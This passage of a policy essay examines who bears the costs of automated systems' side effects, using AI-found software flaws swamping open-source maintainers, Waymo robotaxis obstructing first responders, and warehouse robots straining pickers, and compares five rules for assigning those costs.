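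Anthropic has accepted some responsibility for the extra work. It has put $35 million in credits for its own models toward organizations that help maintainers, according to SecurityWeek. Under its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings, and includes a candidate patch when it has one. But for flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, the policy cuts the usual deadline for publishing details from 90 days to 30 for the most serious and 45 for the rest.

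A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw that nobody has warned users about. It also puts more pressure on maintainers, some of whom had asked for slower disclosures, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, three patches in a row would take more than 30 days, and a small project may have only one person who can write them. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days.

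### Police, paramedics and road crews

Waymo, like Amazon, both develops and runs its machines, but public employees sometimes have to deal with its driverless cars. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco stalled more than 1,500 of the cars, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. First responders moved only about two of those, but stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

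At a hearing in March, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars. Waymo blamed a surge in requests for remote help, but wouldn't say how many cars it had per remote operator. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo would have to pay for spare assistants all year to be ready for such a surge, while the city bore much of the cost of not having them.

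When a robotaxi passenger falls asleep, a remote assistant can only talk through the speakers and then call 911, whereas a taxi driver could shake the passenger awake. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, and only about 3 percent of them ended with a trip to the hospital. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. A sensor that detects breathing might spare paramedics many of these callouts. Austin can't install one in Waymo's cars, but Waymo could design it once and use it in every city.

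Waymo handles dirty seats differently. It charges passengers $50 for a mess they report and $100 if the next rider finds it first, and a former contractor said that cleaners received extra pay for a shift involving a biohazard. Waymo has set a price for cleaning because it loses business when a car is dirty, whereas a wasted ambulance trip costs it very little.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told TTNews that companies lose much of their incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he describes first responders as subsidizing the development and operation of automated vehicles. The evidence for a subsidy is good, but Waymo has had other reasons to improve. After the blackout and the criticism that followed, it adjusted its driving system and gave its hotline staff more training.

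Road crews already set out cones to direct drivers. In May 2026, seven Waymos drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway service. On 5 November, three more Waymos entered a closure on US 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways everywhere, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These reports give the number of cars involved, but not the time crews lost or the extra watching they now have to do.

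### When users keep the gains

The pattern does not hold when people choose a tool themselves, control how they use it and keep the benefit. Businesses used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after a security tool for paying customers launched. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing an Anthropic model. These firms resemble the user in Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's model, who adapts to a system and benefits from the result.

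The burden on a firm can differ from the burden on its programmers. A count of patches doesn't show whether the programmers had help or worked late to finish them. A self-employed programmer who fixes 20 flaws over a weekend has chosen to do it and keeps the better product, while an employee who has to fix them by Monday may get nothing extra.

A customer's satisfaction doesn't settle who should be responsible for mitigation either, because the work can fall on people outside the transaction, such as firefighters. One passenger in Los Angeles slept for nearly an hour after his Waymo arrived, until firefighters opened the door. He paid only the original $8 fare and said the experience made him more likely to use the service.

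### Five rules for one picking station

Five rules for dividing the duties are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a supplier sells a goods-to-person system to separate warehouse firms, and the pods arrive so quickly that pickers get strain injuries. The invented costs are the same as before: $300,000 once for the developer to correct the system, $8,000 per site for a new layout, or $12,000 per site for workers to adapt. Firms reimburse workers for a fifth of their cost through wages.

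| Rule | Cost to everyone at 100 sites | Cost to everyone at 10 sites | Information needed | Control | Where the cost can go next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users adapt by default | $1.2 million | $120,000 | Little beyond the site | Workers control only their own movements | From the firm to its workers |
| Developers must design side effects out | $300,000 | $300,000 | Conditions at every site | Developers control the design but not the targets | Into the system's price |
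| Design first, then safeguards, then instructions | $300,000 | $80,000 | Whether a stronger measure was reasonable | Developer and firm each change what they control | To workers, if instructions replace better measures |
| The firm pays all worker costs and may recover from the developer | $300,000 | $80,000 | Workers' costs and what caused them | The firm controls targets and can press the developer | To the developer, or into lower wages |
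| Workers get consultation and power to stop the system | $300,000 to $800,000 | $80,000 | What workers notice on the job | Workers can halt the system but not redesign it | Harder to leave with workers |

These totals assume that each rule works as intended and costs nothing to run. A strict duty on developers works well with a hundred sites but is wasteful with ten.

Leaving users to adapt is quick, and nobody has to prove who caused the problem. It suits a minor nuisance at a single site, especially when the person who has to adapt also owns the robot. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed environment shaping for side effects that aren't safety-critical, which excludes blocking an ambulance and probably wearing out a worker's shoulder. In a warehouse, leaving users to adapt puts most of the burden on the workers.

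### Requiring developers to design the harm out

A strict duty on developers assigns the cost to the party that can help every customer with one correction. But Saisubramanian and Zilberstein consider it practically impossible to identify all side effects during design, because people use the systems in such varied places. A supplier can't know, for example, that one warehouse has a low ceiling or that another hires mostly older pickers.

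This is a good argument against punishing developers for side effects they couldn't have foreseen, but many side effects are foreseeable. Smith calls the conditions of the San Francisco blackout unusual but foreseeable. Once someone has complained about a side effect, the developer no longer has to predict it. By November, Waymo had known for six months that its cars could drive between cones into closed lanes, and in July the federal road safety agency had written to driverless-car companies about cars ignoring cones at emergency scenes. The problem may be hard to solve, but a company that knows about it can keep its cars off freeways until it's fixed. The objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to a duty to correct known side effects.

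Heavy duties could also delay robots that prevent severe injuries. If robots caused the differences in injuries that Burtch and colleagues found at Amazon, a year's delay at a warehouse with 1,000 workers and Amazon's 2017 injury rates would lead to about 20 extra severe injuries and prevent only about 18 milder ones.

The objection is strongest against a rule that keeps a system out of use until its developer has eliminated every side effect. A regulator could instead let the robots start work with a gap between pods, and allow a shorter gap once injury records show that the faster pace is safe. The robots would still take over the walking from the first day. Firms would get less output at first, so some might still postpone buying the system, but fewer than if they had to wait for a perfect one.

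A design duty also does not cover harm caused by the firm's own targets, which seem to have mattered a great deal at Amazon in 2020. Even if a supplier corrected the pod schedule, a customer could still set a target that few pickers can meet safely.

### Putting the duties in order

An ordered duty, based on the hierarchy of controls, lets the developer use a weaker measure only when a stronger one isn't reasonable. At ten sites, the developer in the example could supply plans for the $8,000 layout instead of spending $300,000 on the system. This duty is more flexible than requiring a perfect design, but the developer has to explain why it didn't choose a stronger measure.

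The same order works for flaws found by AI. Design would mean checking each finding and writing a working patch before reporting it. A safeguard could limit how many open reports a project receives at once. Instructions would tell maintainers how to sort through the reports that still arrive. Some improvements would take very little work. A commenter on Stenberg's post who had worked on similar guidance for the Linux kernel suggested that reports start with a short summary, leave out conjecture and always propose a patch. Whoever sends a report can ask the AI model for all of this in a few minutes, while a maintainer who gets a long, alarming report has to find the useful part.

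The word "reasonable" weakens a duty to mitigate, because a developer that judges its own options will tend to find redesign too expensive and a longer manual adequate. It can calculate its own engineering costs precisely, but it doesn't know what the side effect costs workers at other companies. Without that figure, neither the developer nor a regulator can tell when redesign is worthwhile.

### Charging the deploying firm

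Making deploying firms pay all of their workers' costs would produce that figure. Each firm in the example would face $12,000 in strain and lost time, so it would install the $8,000 layout. If firms could then recover the $8,000 from the developer, a hundred of them would claim $800,000, and the developer would prefer to correct the system for $300,000. With ten customers, the developer would pay the $80,000 in claims and leave the system alone. Each response is the cheapest for that number of customers, and nobody has to count the sites in advance.

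The firm should recover no more than the cost of the cheapest measure available to it. If it could recover the full $12,000, it would have no reason to spend $8,000 on the layout. It also shouldn't recover costs caused by its own targets. If the supplier's manual specifies at most 250 picks an hour and the firm demands 350, the firm should pay the added cost.

Firms might eventually offer lower wages to offset the payments. The rule would still help, because the payment depends on how much strain each site causes. A firm that reduces the strain at its site saves money immediately, even if job applicants can't see the improvement.

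A contract is a good way for a supplier and a warehouse firm to divide costs, but it may not remove the need for a new rule. The two companies know the site better than a legislature does, and they can agree on a maximum pick rate, a response time and a share of any costs. But workers aren't parties to the contract, and if no law or union makes the firm pay for their strain, the companies have no costs from it to divide.

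Cities and open-source maintainers don't share an employer with the people who run the AI system, so the company running it would have to pay them directly. California has moved in this direction with a law that the governor signed in September 2026 and that takes effect in July 2028. Before the law, companies had no duty to send anyone when a driverless car caused an obstruction, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). The law will require them to send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one. If a car blocks an emergency crew for more than 30 minutes after that request, the company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

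The fine penalizes the worst delays, but the company pays nothing for the first half hour after a request. The provision also doesn't cover the paramedics who respond to sleeping passengers. Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, is working on a fee that would reimburse the city for unnecessary emergency calls, according to The Voice of San Francisco's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents*. The fee would come closer to paying for the work itself, but a remote assistant whose company pays for each unnecessary call might hesitate when a passenger is seriously ill. Charging only for unnecessary calls above a yearly allowance would put less pressure on each decision to call.

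### Letting workers stop the system

Workers notice strain before it appears in any record, so consulting them is a cheap way to find side effects. Firms have more reason to listen if workers can stop the system. If the pickers in the example could halt the pods whenever the pace hurt them, their employer would soon pay $8,000 for a new layout. The hundred firms might even jointly pay for the developer's correction, though stopping the pods at one site puts little pressure on a distant supplier.

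Emergency officials need to be able to stop or move a driverless car quickly. When a Waymo was in the way at a shooting in Austin, an officer needed nearly a minute, with the company's help, to take control and drive it into a garage. Near a grass fire in Redwood City in 2025, another officer took about 30 minutes to reach and move a stranded car, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. California's new law will require companies to let emergency officials shut down or move a car remotely, though officials will still have to spend time doing so.

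In a warehouse, the power to pause work could match the scale of the problem. A picker who handles 300 items an hour misses 50 picks by pausing one station for ten minutes, which is a small loss for checking a sore wrist. Halting a whole building loses far more picks, so elected safety representatives could make that decision. Even if the lost minutes didn't count toward a warning, some pickers wouldn't use either power, because they need the job or don't want to leave more work for their colleagues.

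For a site with a separate supplier, the best arrangement is probably to place an ordered duty on the developer, have the deploying firm pay, and let workers pause their own stations. The developer can correct a fault at every site, but only the deploying firm can lower its own targets. Workers can act while the two companies are still arguing about the cause. This arrangement would be more complicated than any single rule, and for a minor nuisance at a few sites it would cost more than it saved.

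### What a workable duty would measure

A duty to reduce the burden on workers requires a way to measure it. A good starting measure is accommodation hours, the time people spend watching, rescuing, checking or waiting for a system. A firm could report these hours for every 100 hours the system runs. Payroll records rarely separate this time, so someone would have to observe shifts or ask workers to keep diaries for a week or two. The count should include people who don't work for the firm, such as paramedics. For software flaws found by AI, the equivalent measures are the time maintainers spend on each report and the share of reports that lead to a fix.

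The firm should record more than each person's average pace. A picker who handles 200 items an hour for half a shift and 400 for the other half averages 300, but the faster half may cause most of the harm. The record should include each person's busiest hours and weeks, the gaps between pods, and how often people manage to pause. It should also include which bins people use, because counting repetitions alone would miss awkward reaches.

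Injury measures should combine lost-time and restricted-duty cases, so that moving an injured worker to lighter work doesn't count as an improvement. They should also include the number of days each case lasts. Records of visits to the on-site clinic would help catch strain that never becomes a recordable injury. A single site may have too few injuries to reveal a pattern. At Amazon's 2024 rate, a warehouse with 50 full-time workers would average three recordable injuries a year, so a count of two or four would mean very little. A supplier with a hundred such customers could compare about 300 injuries a year, preferably with records from before each site installed the system and from similar sites without it.

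The supplier would therefore need data from its customers, with names removed, and would have a duty to investigate when the same problem appeared at several sites. It would also depend much less on foresight, because it would hear early about problems it couldn't predict.

A firm that has to pay for accommodation hours has a reason to hide some of them, as some Amazon warehouses reportedly did with staff hours. But robots log their own stoppages. If a robot's log showed 40 stoppages in a week and the firm reported no time spent rescuing it, an inspector or a safety representative would know to investigate the discrepancy.
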